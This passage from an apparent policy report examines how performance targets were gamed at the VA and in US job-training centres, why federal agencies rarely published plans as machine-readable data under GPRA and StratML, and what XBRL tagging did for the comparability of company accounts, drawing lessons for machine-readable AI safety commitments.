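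The hospital also lacked a usable history of changes. VA had not switched on certain audit controls in its record system, which limited investigators' ability to tell whether anyone had maliciously altered the waiting list. VA enabled the controls nationwide at the investigators' request. A version history would have made rebooked appointments easier to spot, but it would not have helped detect a false desired date that a scheduler entered the first time.

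People inside VA already knew about the problem. A 2010 memorandum had described many of the scheduling tricks. The regional office found violations of scheduling policy in Phoenix in January 2012 and again in May 2013. That month, a senior official waived that year's requirement for hospital directors to certify that they were following the policy. VA's leaders didn't make anyone correct the problems that the reviews had found.

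### Job-training centres

The other well-documented American case, the Job Training Partnership Act, predates GPRA. Training centres that met their performance standards under the Act typically received extra money. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) used data from 1987 to 1989 to study how centres reported their results so as to maximise these awards.

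Centres could gain from choosing when to record that a trainee had left the programme. Suppose a centre gets an award if at least 60 percent of the trainees it reports that year have jobs. Near the end of the year it has 100 trainees to report, of whom 58 have jobs. If it reports them all, it misses the award. If it waits until the next year to report five of the unemployed trainees, it can report 58 out of 95, or 61 percent, and get the money even though no more trainees have found work.

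Courty and Marschke found that gaming the reports hurt the organisation's true goal. It can, for example, take up time that staff would otherwise spend on useful work.

Because the programme also had a randomised evaluation, researchers could compare a centre's reported results with an estimate of what its training achieved. The two can differ greatly. If 80 of a centre's 100 trainees find jobs, but 75 would have found one anyway, the training has helped five people. Another centre may place only 50 of its 100 trainees but help 20 who would otherwise have stayed unemployed. A standard based on the number of trainees who find jobs would reward the first centre.

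*The Performance of Performance Standards* found that short-run measures were only weakly, and sometimes perversely, related to the programme's long-run impact. It also found that "cream skimming", or choosing applicants who would do well anyway, made little difference to the programme's efficiency.

*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), a book of later studies with the same title, reports that cream skimming was an important feature of the programme, but that eligibility rules, applicants' own choices and lack of information also affected who took part. The targets therefore do not explain every difference between groups.

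The book also gives an American example of the ratchet problem. Federal and state officials wanted continuous improvement, which gave centres a reason to perform worse at first so that they had room to improve. In 2002, after a new law had replaced the original programme, GAO found that in some places the need to meet performance levels might still be the main factor in deciding who received services.

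### What these cases show about GPRA

Both cases are evidence of what can happen when someone adds large rewards to the kind of measure that GPRA requires agencies to publish, but neither is direct evidence of gaming under GPRA. VA has to publish goals and reports under the act, but in Phoenix the pressure came from performance contracts, bonuses and managers' demands. The job-training standards had their own law and money.

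Low stakes probably reduce gaming. *A General Test of Gaming*, by Courty and Marschke, tests whether a measure follows an organisation's true goal less closely once the measure has been activated. If people are gaming the measure, they raise the figure without achieving as much of what it represents, so its correlation with the goal should fall. Data from a public-sector organisation fitted this prediction. But a manager who loses nothing by missing a goal may also give it little attention, and the early GPRA surveys suggest that many did.

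Measuring outcomes helps only if the agency chooses the right ones. How quickly patients are seen and whether trainees find work are closer to what the public wants than hours of staff training, but these measures were still easy to distort, partly because staff could influence the dates that determined the result. Measuring what a programme changed is a harder test, but it usually takes longer and may require an experiment.

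There is stronger evidence that leadership reviews get people to use data than that they prevent gaming. Moynihan and Lavertu found that performance information was used more where managers thought their leaders were committed to it and where employees discussed performance with each other. They suggest that quarterly reviews focus on why a goal matters and what the measures imply for managing the programme. But Helman was committed to her goal, and the posters and pay linked to it added to the pressure. A leader who asks only whether the number has improved can make gaming worse.

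Independent auditors with access to over a million emails, and to schedulers willing to talk, exposed the false waiting times. An auditor looking only at the published averages would probably have approved them. Bevan and Hood also see independent evaluators as a possible way to limit cheating, but note that most English evaluators had only limited independence.

GAO's advice after Phoenix was slightly different. In its 2015 report, GAO advised agencies to strengthen the link between individual performance and agency results, for instance through senior executives' performance plans. That makes sense if the main problem is that nobody feels responsible for the goal. It is riskier where the same people are responsible for the goal, control the data and receive a bonus for success. A company that pays its safety staff for meeting published goals would face the same risk.

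### What has improved since 2010

GAO credits OMB and the agencies with making more use of performance information in decisions, defining goals and responsibilities more clearly and reporting more consistently. In 2015 about 80 percent of GAO's 69 recommendations on the 2010 act were still outstanding. By July 2025 OMB and the agencies had fully implemented 94 of 114 recommendations, and GAO had closed two others because they were no longer valid. The 18 that remained open were all for OMB.

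These figures are also performance measures and have some of the usual weaknesses. For example, GAO had asked OMB to publish results at the end of each cross-agency goal period. GAO counted this request as implemented in April 2025 because the Federal Agency Performance Act of 2024 requires OMB to publish them. The law made future reporting more likely, but OMB had not yet shown that it would comply.

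The 2010 act requires the cross-agency goals to cover five areas of management, but the 2022 set omitted two of them, information technology and federal property. In GAO's 2021 focus groups, performance specialists and government fellows had suggested giving each goal its own money and staff, and appointing co-leaders to improve continuity. The 2022 set nevertheless ended when the administration did, after about two and a half years.

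The 2024 act required OMB to develop new goals in 2025 and publish them by February 2026. In September 2025, OMB told GAO it was working on the timing and the missing areas. As of July, OMB had not commented on GAO's recommendation to set measurable customer-service goals.

Most of the open recommendations concern a more basic requirement of the 2010 act, that OMB publish a list of all federal programmes. The list would help readers find programmes in different agencies with the same aim. In September 2024, more than 13 years after the act became law, GAO found that the government still had no complete list.

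## The federal duty to publish plans as data, and the StratML standard

Machine-readable safety commitments have a close precedent in US law. Since fiscal year 2012, federal agencies have been required to publish their plans and results in machine-readable form, and a suitable format already existed when the law passed. Ten years later, an open-data group knew of no agency that had adopted the format. OMB still collects agencies' plans as links to documents.

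### What section 10 requires

Section 10 of the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010 requires each agency to produce its plans and reports "in searchable, machine-readable formats" and make them available on a central government website, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Federal Government and agency performance plans*. An agency may not spend money on printing them for anyone outside the agency except Congress.

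"Searchable" and "machine-readable" ask for different things. A PDF with selectable text is searchable but not normally machine-readable. Section 10 doesn't define either word.

The section gave OMB until June 1, 2012 to issue guidance on publishing performance information online. The section doesn't name a format, set a penalty or make anyone responsible for checking the files.

### How StratML works

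Strategy Markup Language (StratML) is an XML format for plans and performance reports. In XML, a pair of labels in angle brackets marks where each item, called an element, begins and ends.

Part 1 of StratML covers strategic plans. Its elements include an organisation's mission, vision, values, goals, objectives and stakeholders, plus identifiers and dates. An American version dates from 2009, before section 10 became law. ISO published it as an international standard, ISO 17469-1, in *Document management* (2015) and confirmed the standard in September 2025.

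Part 2 adds what a performance report needs, mainly performance indicators, with target and actual results, and stakeholders' roles. It is only an American standard, and according to StratML's home page, which its promoters run, the international version is on hold until enough countries join the work. Part 3, a set of optional extras, is a recommended practice from an industry association.

Here is a simplified fragment in the style of Part 2, using the invented figures for homeless veterans from the discussion of GPRA:

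```xml
<Objective>
  <Name>Veterans' homelessness</Name>
  <Identifier>va-2027-03</Identifier>
  <Stakeholder>
    <Name>Deputy Secretary</Name>
    <Role>Goal leader</Role>
  </Stakeholder>
  <PerformanceIndicator ValueChainStage="Outcome">
    <MeasurementDimension>Homeless on one night</MeasurementDimension>
    <UnitOfMeasurement>Veterans</UnitOfMeasurement>
    <TargetResult>
      <EndDate>2027-09-30</EndDate>
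      <NumberOfUnits>27000</NumberOfUnits>
    </TargetResult>
    <ActualResult>
      <EndDate>2027-09-30</EndDate>
      <NumberOfUnits>28500</NumberOfUnits>
    </ActualResult>
  </PerformanceIndicator>
</Objective>
```

The objective has a name for people and an identifier for software, so another document can link directly to it rather than to a 90-page plan. The stakeholder is the official responsible for the objective. The indicator is marked as an outcome, meaning a change in the world rather than an activity such as opening shelters. The next two lines give what the agency counts and the unit. The target is 27,000 by the end of the fiscal year, and the result is 28,500.

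A program could subtract the target from the result for every objective in government. But it would need more information to identify the missed targets, because this fragment doesn't indicate that a lower number is better. If the objective were to increase the number of graduates, 28,500 against a target of 27,000 would be a success.

StratML also standardizes the structure of a document but not the terms for what is measured, so one department can write "homeless on one night" and another "veterans without stable housing", and software can't determine whether both departments are counting the same people.

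The standard also does not ensure that a plan is good. ISO explicitly excludes guidance on writing high-quality plans, beyond listing the basic elements they should contain. Part 1 has no field for a target, so OMB's unmeasurable customer-service goal of 2022 could have been encoded as a valid Part 1 file.

ISO also says that an agency could update one goal without sending the whole plan through the bureaucracy again, and that organisations with similar goals could find each other. These are the aims of the standard's designers, and ISO's text contains no evidence that anyone has achieved them.

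### What agencies published

Agencies have mostly published their plans as documents rather than as data. StratML's *Strategy Markup Language Documents* lists the 2018 plans of 22 agencies, 19 of them with a link to a PDF. It says the agencies had "again failed to comply" with section 10, so Owen Ambur, who chairs the StratML Committee, converted their plans to StratML himself.

By 2020 the duty to publish plans as data had applied to every agency for eight years, but OMB was planning only a small trial. According to that year's edition of Circular A-11, OMB's budget instructions to agencies, OMB would work with "a few agencies" on machine-readable components of their next plans and reports (quoted in Ambur 2020, *Federal Data Strategy Priorities for 2021*). Agencies were also to explore sending data directly to Performance.gov, the government's central website for this information.

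Ambur presented this on November 2, 2020. On December 23, according to MeriTalk, OMB removed the section of the circular that required agencies to evaluate their programmes' performance under GPRA. OMB said the reporting framework did not lead to "impactful change or measurable efficiencies". The circular has performance sections again, but any results of the trial are hard to find.

The best-known assessment of compliance is a letter to the President's Management Council from Nick Hart, president of the Data Foundation, which promotes open data. In *Publication of Quadrennial Federal Agency Strategic Plans in Standard Machine-Readable Formats*, Hart (2022) wrote that, to the foundation's knowledge, no federal agency had voluntarily adopted the international standard. New strategic plans were due within weeks, and he urged agencies to take the "simple" extra step of converting them to the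 standard.

Hart's statement covers only StratML. An agency could have met section 10 with another machine-readable format, and the letter doesn't say whether any did. Hart also isn't a neutral observer, since the letter recommends StratML and Ambur had presented at the foundation's forum in 2020. But an advocate would have had good reason to name an agency that was using the standard. Nobody seems to have published a count of compliant agencies since then.

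The August 2025 edition of the circular repeats the existing duty. OMB's *Agency Performance Planning and Reporting* (2025) says the act requires each agency to publish its annual plan and report "in machine-readable format" on its own website and on Performance.gov, but doesn't name a format. This edition appears to be the latest, and GAO was still treating it as OMB's current guidance in June 2026.

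The circular comes close to a schema. It lists what a plan should contain, including two to five strategic goals, performance targets, milestones and a responsible official for each performance goal. A report should compare results with targets and include five previous years of results where applicable. But the circular presents these requirements as an outline for a document, with recommended lengths such as one to three sentences for the mission statement. Under OMB's *Public Reporting and Agency Submission Timeline* (2025), an agency then posts the document on its website and emails OMB a link.

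Abandoned goals are harder to notice in documents than in structured data. OMB says an agency need not report results for a performance goal it dropped during fiscal year 2025, so a reader would have to compare two annual plans to see that the goal was gone. If each goal had a permanent identifier, a query could list every goal that had a target but never a reported result.

### Performance.gov

The central website, Performance.gov, has done somewhat better than the agencies' own files. GAO reports that in December 2019 OMB and the General Services Administration added dashboards to the site and let visitors download the underlying data. This showed that OMB could publish some performance information as data without making every agency learn a new format.

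A central site also depends on whoever runs it. Route Fifty's *Government performance data* (2016) pointed out that ExpectMore.gov, the Bush administration's equivalent of Performance.gov, went offline after Bush left office. It warned that Performance.gov might also go offline after Obama left, and called for agencies to publish the data themselves.

Performance.gov was still online in mid-2026 but held little about the current administration's results. OMB had scheduled quarterly updates on agencies' priority goals for April 2, 2026, and on cross-agency goals for April 23. In June, GAO found that OMB had archived the previous administration's material and posted a new President's Management Agenda, but had not otherwise updated the site.

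The agenda has eight goals and 30 objectives. OMB said the agenda fulfilled the legal requirement for cross-agency priority goals, but by June it hadn't designated which ones were those goals. GAO asked in December and again in March, and got no answer. A required field for the type of goal would have made OMB designate them when it published the agenda.

### Why the duty produced so little

The most obvious explanation is that Section 10 doesn't name a format, but that explains only why agencies' files might not have matched, not why so few seem to exist. An agency couldn't be sure which kind of file would comply, and a lawyer could always claim that a searchable PDF was good enough. But StratML was available throughout, and ISO notes that another OMB circular directs agencies to use international consensus standards where applicable. An agency could also have posted a simple spreadsheet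 of its targets and results.

Agencies also didn't have to use a validator, a program that checks a file against a schema and lists the errors. StratML's schema is free, so they could have checked their own files, but OMB's procedure works just as well with a link to a PDF. A system that rejected anything but valid StratML would have revealed each failure on the day it happened. I doubt that would have been enough without someone willing to act on the failures. GAO told OMB in 2016 that Performance.gov didn't meet all its legal reporting requirements, and almost ten years later OMB still hadn't fully addressed GAO's recommendation.

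The lack of consequences seems more important, because agencies and OMB have also neglected duties that involve no technical difficulty. A 2024 law requires agencies to review progress on their strategic goals every year, but three of the four agencies GAO examined held no review in 2025. State said it was busy with restructuring, and Treasury worked on its next strategic plan instead. The General Services Administration said OMB had told it not to hold one, but gave GAO no documentation.

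But agencies also publish their plans as PDFs, even though they face no obvious penalty for failing to do so. According to StratML, only four of the 22 agencies on the 2018 list missed that year's deadline. One difference is that people inside government ask for the documents. Under OMB's timetable, agencies must submit drafts for its review in the months before the budget and publish the final plans alongside it, and nobody in that process needs a data file.

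This suggests that the shortage of users mattered a great deal. In its December 2020 memo, OMB complained that Congress had not held a hearing focused on performance data "for years", but OMB had a reason to stress this because it was justifying the removal of its own reporting instructions. OMB's own record doesn't help settle the matter, because by June 2026 it had still not fully followed GAO's 2013 recommendation to track a full set of measures for Performance.gov, including visitors' satisfaction, and set goals for them where appropriate.

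GAO found that agency managers' reported use of performance information in decisions had risen significantly by 2020, compared with earlier surveys. But managers can get the figures from their own staff and systems, so their increased use creates little pressure to publish a file for outsiders, whom section 10 would help most.

The causes also reinforce each other. Programmers have little reason to build a search tool until agencies publish files, which agencies have little reason to do while no tool can read them. A regulator can break this cycle by requiring publication and enforcing the requirement, as happened with XBRL for listed companies.

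If California or New York only added the words "machine-readable" to its AI law, developers would probably keep posting PDFs. The state would also have to name a format and reject files that didn't fit it. Unlike Congress in 2010, it would already have users for the data. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute now search developers' documents for evidence by hand and could use the data immediately.

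### Ambur's collection

Ambur and a few collaborators, working as volunteers, have built the nearest thing to a working version of section 10, a collection of more than 5,800 StratML files by StratML's own count. Most are conversions of other organisations' plans, including those of federal departments, the Ford Foundation and the Sioux Falls Development Foundation. The collection also includes a file on one strategic goal from GAO's performance report for fiscal year 2025, with targets for 2026.

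The collection shows that one standard can hold plans from very different organisations and that a small group can convert thousands of them, but not that the organisations want their plans in that format. In November 2021, before the next round of agency plans, Ambur asked for help getting agencies to comply "to save me from having to do it for them again". When the plans came out, he started converting them again.

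There is little sign that many people use the files. StratML describes its collection as "prototypical", with the hope that organisations will eventually maintain their own. Most of the search tools it lists have been abandoned. The software company MarkLogic dropped a promising prototype when the developer left. Another prototype let users search particular fields but returned whole documents, so it offered no advantage over an ordinary Google search. It later went offline. In January 2023, neither Google nor Bing seemed to be indexing the collection's new folder of XML files.

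StratML now has its own search service, AboutThem.info, which its promoters say can query the whole collection. They give no figures for visitors or searches, and no independent study of its use seems to exist. ISO's confirmation of the standard in 2025 doesn't show how widely it is used, since a standard can remain valid with few adopters.

The collection includes many documents about AI, such as the White House's AI Action Plan and the Defense Department's AI strategies. No frontier developer's safety framework has turned up in it, although one could be among its miscellaneous plans. The collection also includes StratML's *Mitigating Artificial Ignorance Through Duty-to-Know Governance*, a model plan that ChatGPT produced in a conversation prompted by a newspaper article about Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic made none of the commitments in that plan.

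Language models have made conversion much easier, so a volunteer could now convert every developer's framework in a few days. But the results may include things the publisher never wrote. According to a note in StratML's *OMB Circular A-136 Financial Reporting Requirements*, ChatGPT inferred the file from OMB's circular, and Goal 9, on integration, was added to make implicit relationships explicit. The note is in a separate free-text field, so a program that extracted OMB's goals from the file would return Goal 9 with all the others.

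## How XBRL tags company accounts, and whether it made them comparable

Unlike federal agencies, which could ignore the duty to publish their plans as data, listed American companies had to publish their accounts that way. Since 2009, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has phased in a rule that they file in XBRL, a format with a shared dictionary of labels. Software can now read the accounts easily, but it is less certain that it can compare them, partly because the SEC lets companies invent their own labels.

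### How a number becomes a fact

XBRL stands for eXtensible Business Reporting Language. XBRL US (2026), the American branch of the nonprofit consortium that maintains it, describes it as an open standard that works in several file formats, including XML, JSON and CSV. In XBRL, a reported number is a "fact" with several parts. Suppose a fictional grocery chain, Alder Foods, made a gross profit of $400 million in 2025, meaning its revenue minus the cost of the goods it sold:

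| Part of the fact | Content |
|---|---|
| Tag | us-gaap:GrossProfit |
| Company | Alder Foods |
| Period | January 1 to December 31, 2025 |
| Unit | US dollars |
| Value | 400,000,000 |

A taxonomy defines each tag, and American companies use one based on US GAAP, the country's accounting rules. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes those rules, also provides the taxonomy, which contains thousands of tags. Each entry explains an item in words and lists some technical properties, such as whether the item is measured over a period, like profit, or at a single moment, like cash in the bank. Tags from this shared taxonomy have the prefix "us-gaap", while custom tags have the company's own prefix.

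A filing also records how its items add up, so that software can check the arithmetic. If Alder reports revenue of $1,000 million and a cost of sales of $600 million, but somebody types a gross profit of $40 million instead of $400 million, the check fails. FEI Daily's *SEC's Dear CFO Letter on XBRL Calculation Requirements* covers a 2014 letter in which the SEC asked companies to include all the required calculation relationships. Other rules test one fact at a time. The SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026) describes a free check for negative values in items that can only be positive or zero. Neither kind of rule would detect that Alder had inflated both its revenue and its gross profit by $50 million, because the figures would still add up.

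At first, companies wrote a readable report and then tagged a copy of the data in a separate file. Inline XBRL puts the tags inside the readable report, roughly like this:

```xml
<ix:nonFraction name="us-gaap:GrossProfit"
  contextRef="alder-2025" unitRef="usd"
  decimals="-6" scale="6">400</ix:nonFraction>
```

A person sees only "400" in a table headed "millions of dollars". Software reads the tag, looks up "alder-2025" elsewhere in the file to find the company and the dates, and adds six zeros. The SEC adopted Inline XBRL in 2018 and required the largest companies to use it from June 2019 and the smallest from June 2021.

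### One query, two companies

Alder has a rival, Birch Foods, which made $450 million in 2025 and calls the figure "gross margin". An analyst asks a database for every grocer's gross profit that year. The answer depends on which tag Birch chose:

| | Birch uses the standard tag | Birch uses a custom tag |
|---|---|---|
| Tag on Birch's figure | us-gaap:GrossProfit | birch:GrossMargin |
| Companies in the answer | Alder and Birch | Alder |
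| Combined gross profit | $850 million | $400 million |
| Largest gross profit | Birch | Alder |

The query in the right-hand column leaves out one of the two grocers without giving an error message. An analyst will notice this when following two grocers, but probably not when following 4,000 companies.

Birch would be breaking the rules. A company may create a tag "if and only if" the standard list has no appropriate one, and using a different name for the same thing does not justify a new tag. The SEC's *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates* (2014) gives the same example, a company that writes "gross margin" when the standard tag is "gross profit".

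Two companies can use the same standard tag correctly and still report figures that aren't comparable, because their accounting differs. Suppose Alder includes home deliveries in its cost of sales, while Birch includes them in selling, general and administrative expense (SG&A). If Birch spends $60 million on deliveries, its gross profit by Alder's method is only $390 million, so Alder's is actually higher.

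### The tags came last

The SEC started with the companies best able to afford the work:

| Companies following US GAAP | Main statements | Detailed footnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Over $5 billion of publicly held shares | 2009 | One year later |
| Other "large accelerated filers", with at least $700 million | 2010 | One year later |
| All the rest | 2011 | One year later |

By then, listed American companies had been filing audited accounts since the 1930s, and FASB had been writing accounting standards since 1973. Much of FASB's work aimed to make accounts comparable. *Centralized Electronic Disclosure System and Financial Statement Comparability* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) cites research on 211 standards and updates from about 40 years. FASB had started 42 percent of them because companies were treating similar transactions differently, and another 10 percent to bring American accounts closer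 to international ones.

The SEC's online filing system, EDGAR, solved the problem of slow public access to company reports in the 1990s, long before the SEC required XBRL. In the late 1970s, the main public source of these reports was the SEC's reference rooms in Washington, and an annual report could take 12 to 18 business days to get there from the SEC's own mailroom.

XBRL labelled items that accountants had already defined and auditors already checked. Gross profit, for example, had a fairly settled meaning before it had a tag, whereas most of the terms in AI developers' safety frameworks do not.

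Shared definitions don't guarantee comparable accounts either. Many countries require listed companies to use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). *What Drives the Comparability Effect of Mandatory IFRS Adoption?* found that the overall effect on comparability was marginal. It attributed this to uneven compliance and tested that explanation with hand-collected data on German and Italian companies. According to a summary on the LSE blog, only companies that complied closely became much more comparable, and the effect was larger in countries with tighter enforcement. Listed companies became less comparable with private companies in the same country, which had kept the old national rules.

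### Studies of the US mandate

In the best-known study of the American mandate, *Effects of the SEC's XBRL mandate on financial reporting comparability*, Dhole, Lobo and colleagues (2015) report that companies' financial statements became less comparable in the first years after the rule. Companies that used more custom tags also had less comparable statements. Selling, general and administrative expenses became less comparable, while the comparability of depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on buildings and equipment, did not change.

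Dhole and colleagues link this difference to how much discretion companies have over each item. Birch, for example, can move $60 million into or out of SG&A by classifying its delivery costs differently.

It is harder to say why tagging would make accounts less comparable, since a tag doesn't change the amount a company reports. Perhaps some companies reorganised their statements when they had to tag them, or felt freer to present items in their own way once they could create their own tags. The phase-in also overlapped with the recovery from the financial crisis, which may have made companies in the same industry look less alike regardless of XBRL. The link between custom tags and low comparability may not be causal either, because unusual accounts are harder to compare and also need more custom tags.

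Yang, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *Impact of XBRL on financial statement structural comparability*, reached the opposite conclusion, finding that comparability improved significantly and consistently after the mandate. But they studied the structure of financial statements, and two companies with similar structures can still report amounts that aren't comparable. Alder and Birch, for example, might list the same items in the same order but disagree about where delivery costs belong. The two studies are therefore compatible. The SEC's 2026 report to Congress cites a later version of Yang and colleagues' work as evidence that XBRL made reporting more consistent, and Dhole and colleagues' study as evidence against.

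*When more is less* (Ma, 2024), a more recent doctoral dissertation, supports the finding on custom tags. It found that complex financial statements are less comparable and that custom tags reduce comparability further. Ma used the staggered introduction of Inline XBRL to help separate cause from correlation. Custom tags were also associated with more missing values for key variables in commercial databases. The analyst who lost Birch had the same problem, but these gaps affect everyone who buys the data.

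Standard tags don't seem to have sped up the database companies' work either. *Does XBRL help improve data processing efficiency?* measured how long Compustat, a widely used database, took to finalise its data after a company filed its annual report. In a sample of 61,898 observations, XBRL made no significant difference.

Tags have given researchers a new way to measure comparability. *An XBRL-Based Measure of Financial Statement Comparability* measures how much companies in the same industry report the same tagged items. Companies with more overlap had better analyst forecasts and were less likely to have to correct their accounts later. The measure is useful for comparing companies today, but it can't settle whether the mandate made accounts more comparable, because researchers can't calculate the overlap for years before the tags existed.

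### Evidence from other countries

The largest measured improvement came when countries began to collect company reports in one central electronic system, a simpler change than tagging. Most of the files in these systems were PDFs or web pages. Li and colleagues studied the change in 28 countries and regions from 1992 to 2017, with a sample of 25,362 companies and 259,775 company-years.

Li and colleagues measured comparability through accruals, the part of a company's profit that doesn't match the cash it received and paid in the period. If similar companies have similar accruals, they are probably treating similar transactions the same way. The researchers then compared the change in comparability in countries that had adopted a central system with the change over the same period in countries that hadn't yet adopted one. Comparability rose by more than 20 percent of its average level.

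Two things may explain why XBRL made accounts more comparable. Companies can copy their competitors' accounting more easily when they can find it, and they have more reason to make their own accounts comparable when investors can look at many companies at once. The effect was indeed stronger in highly competitive industries and those that depend on outside finance. It was also stronger where a regulator ran the system and where the regulatory environment was better.

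Li and colleagues mention the contrast with Dhole's result and argue that central filing does more than XBRL to make company reports easier to use, since XBRL arrived in places that already had central filing. That seems plausible, because moving reports from a reading room in Washington to a website is a bigger change than adding tags to a website. It suggests that a shared repository for AI developers' safety documents, which are scattered across their own sites, could help even before anyone agrees on tags.

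*Impact of XBRL adoption on financial reporting quality* (Tawiah and Borgi, 2022) used data on 98 countries between 2005 and 2018. It found that countries that adopted XBRL had higher reporting quality, and that the relationship was stronger in developing countries. Reporting quality is broader than comparability, though. The study also counted a country as an adopter if it required XBRL in any industry, such as banking, so some adopters may have had very few companies using it.

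Italy made unlisted companies tag their main financial statements first and the notes later. Ramassa and Roncagliolo interviewed Italian accountants about tagging the notes. The accountants saw better comparability between companies as the main benefit. But companies did not disclose more data, and the taxonomy may have made it harder to include voluntary information.

### How many tags are custom

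Regulators handle this problem differently, and CPA Australia distinguishes policies that forbid custom tags, restrict them or allow them. A ban helps keep accounts comparable by making companies use only tags from the shared dictionary, but it stops them from creating tags for items specific to their business. The SEC restricts custom tags and publishes how often companies use them.

The rate is the share of a company's line-item tags that are its own. A company with 500 such tags, 85 of them custom, has a rate of 17 percent. The SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024) page collects the yearly averages for annual reports:

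| Year | Large accelerated filers | Accelerated filers | Non-accelerated filers | Smaller reporting companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 18% | 18% | 21% | 16% |
| 2018 | 18% | 18% | 18% | 16% |
| 2019 | 16% | 18% | 17% | 17% |
| 2020 | 20% | 20% | 21% | 19% |
| 2021 | down | down | down | up |
| 2022 | flat | flat | flat | flat |
| 2023 | down | flat | down | down |
| 2024 | flat, at 16% | down, to 16% | down | down |

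The first three groups are ordered from larger companies to smaller ones. "Smaller reporting company" is a separate status, generally for companies with less than $250 million of publicly held shares or with low revenue. A company can have this status and also belong to one of the other groups.

Across all companies, 20 percent of tags were custom in 2014. After a decade of guidance and better software, the rate was still 18 percent in 2023 and 17 percent in 2024, according to XBRL US (2025). The comparison is only approximate, because the SEC excluded text-related tags through 2020 and doesn't list that exclusion for later years. The jump in 2020 came before this change. The pandemic may have given companies things to report that the taxonomy didn't cover, but that is a guess.

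The average is also a poor measure of how much custom tags hinder comparison, because it counts a custom tag on a minor footnote the same as one on gross profit. XBRL US (2018) reported another SEC figure for 2017, 9 percent for companies using US GAAP, which is half the rate in the yearly series. The lower figure may cover only the main statements. The SEC's *IFRS* (2025) review, which covers companies using the international standards, tracks the main statements and the whole filing separately. Those companies had a rate of 16 percent in 2017, their first year of compulsory XBRL, compared with the 9 percent for companies using US GAAP.

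A falling custom tag rate is usually a good sign, but a company can also lower its rate by using a standard tag that doesn't fit. *Custom tags decline* (2025), from XBRL International, the consortium behind the standard, interprets the latest figures as a sign that companies are aligning with the taxonomy. Cooley's *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks* lists using the wrong standard tag first and creating an unnecessary custom tag second. Its example of the first error is a company that tags share-based pay as a generic "expense". An analyst who queried the data would find that figure among ordinary expenses and have no reason to doubt it.

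### Why companies invent tags

Some custom tags come from the software. For a 2014 review, SEC staff looked at filings up to October 2013 and picked out companies where more than 50 percent of tags were custom. About 96 percent of these were smaller companies, meaning those in the last phase of the mandate. The SEC had expected the reverse, because smaller companies should have simpler accounts. Of these smaller companies, 64 percent used one of the same three outside firms to prepare their files.

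The staff also read the custom tags. Larger companies with high rates of custom tags generally had good reasons for creating them. They often adapted the wording of a similar standard definition to show a material difference. Smaller companies in the sample had repeatedly created custom tags where a standard one was available.

Other custom tags seem to reflect problems inside the company. *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (2025) found that American companies with weak internal controls (the procedures that keep financial records accurate) were more likely to create custom tags in their annual reports. Companies with excessive custom tags were more likely to receive comment letters, in which the SEC questions a filing and asks for an explanation. After this scrutiny, companies used a smaller proportion of custom tags, and the custom tags that the SEC had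 reviewed made the reports more informative for investors.

In a doctoral thesis, *Three Studies on eXtensible Business Reporting Language*, Dai found a similar pattern for corporate governance. Companies with weaker governance had higher custom tag rates, and the part of the rate that governance explained predicted worse operating performance and lower stock returns. Dai concludes that managers use custom tags opportunistically. This may be true of some, but a badly run company is also likely to have careless staff and cheap software, and the SEC's finding about the three outside firms supports that explanation. The cause makes little difference to an analyst who can't find Birch's gross profit. It matters more to a regulator, who can fix bad software with guidance but may need penalties for concealment.

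Scrutiny seems to help in either case, though the SEC still has much work to do. In September 2023, nine years after its review of custom tags, it published a sample letter for companies with missing, inconsistent or unique tags, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC Presses Companies on Consistent Electronic Tagging Mandate* (2023) reported.

### When a custom tag is worth having

Custom tags can also help readers. *Extended XBRL Tags and Financial Analysts' Forecast Error and Dispersion* found that more custom tags were associated with smaller errors in analysts' profit forecasts and less disagreement between analysts. Companies that need many custom tags may also be harder to forecast, so this result relies on instrumental variables, a statistical method for isolating variation in custom tagging that doesn't result from such differences.

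This result came from custom tags in the footnotes. Custom tags in the main statements were associated with slightly larger errors and more disagreement, but the relationship was marginal. The study covers forecasts by professionals who follow a company closely, so it doesn't contradict Ma's finding that custom tags make companies less comparable. An analyst can understand Birch better because of its detailed notes and still be unable to compare it with 50 other grocers.

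The difference between footnotes and main statements makes sense because the main statements contain the totals that people compare, while the footnotes often break those totals down. Suppose Birch has "other liabilities" of $50 million, including $30 million in deposits that it owes farmers for reusable crates, and the taxonomy has no tag for crate deposits. If Birch puts the standard tag on the $50 million and a custom tag on the $30 million in a note, a query for other liabilities still finds the total, and anyone who reads the note can see how much of it is crate deposits. If Birch instead splits the total into two custom-tagged lines on its balance sheet and reports no total, the query won't find Birch's other liabilities.

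A custom tag is most useful when it describes something the taxonomy lacks and leaves the nearest standard total in place. It prevents comparison when it replaces a standard item, as "gross margin" did. A tag's location is only a rough guide to its usefulness, because a company can also rename an ordinary item in a footnote, and an important new item may belong in the main statements. Readers need a definition to tell whether a custom tag describes something new or replaces a standard item. The SEC encouraged detailed definitions in 2014 but did not require them.

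Custom tags can also show where a taxonomy is missing standard tags. SEC staff thought improvements to the taxonomy had probably contributed to the early fall in custom tags at large companies, and XBRL International suspects that the flat rate among these companies in 2024 is a sign of remaining gaps. If ten grocers each invent a tag for crate deposits, FASB can add a standard one for them to use in their next reports. But somebody first has to notice that the ten tags mean the same thing, which is difficult if the grocers never defined them.

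## What XBRL did for auditing, errors and investors

The SEC wanted XBRL to do more than make accounts comparable. It said that tagged data could give investors quicker access to figures and help companies prepare them more accurately (quoted in Williams, 2015, *The Prediction of Future Earnings Using Financial Statement Information*). Researchers have since found some gains in audits, share trading and companies' conduct. But companies still file tags that don't match their printed accounts, and US rules don't require auditors to check the tags.

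### What an auditor checks

Suppose Alder Foods, the fictional grocery chain, reports a gross profit of $400 million. Its auditor tests a sample of sales and supplier invoices, watches a stock count and gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company fairly. That opinion covers the "400" printed in the table, but the auditor doesn't have to check the tag, period, unit or scale attached to it. If the scale were wrong and software read the gross profit as $400, the audit opinion would still be correct.

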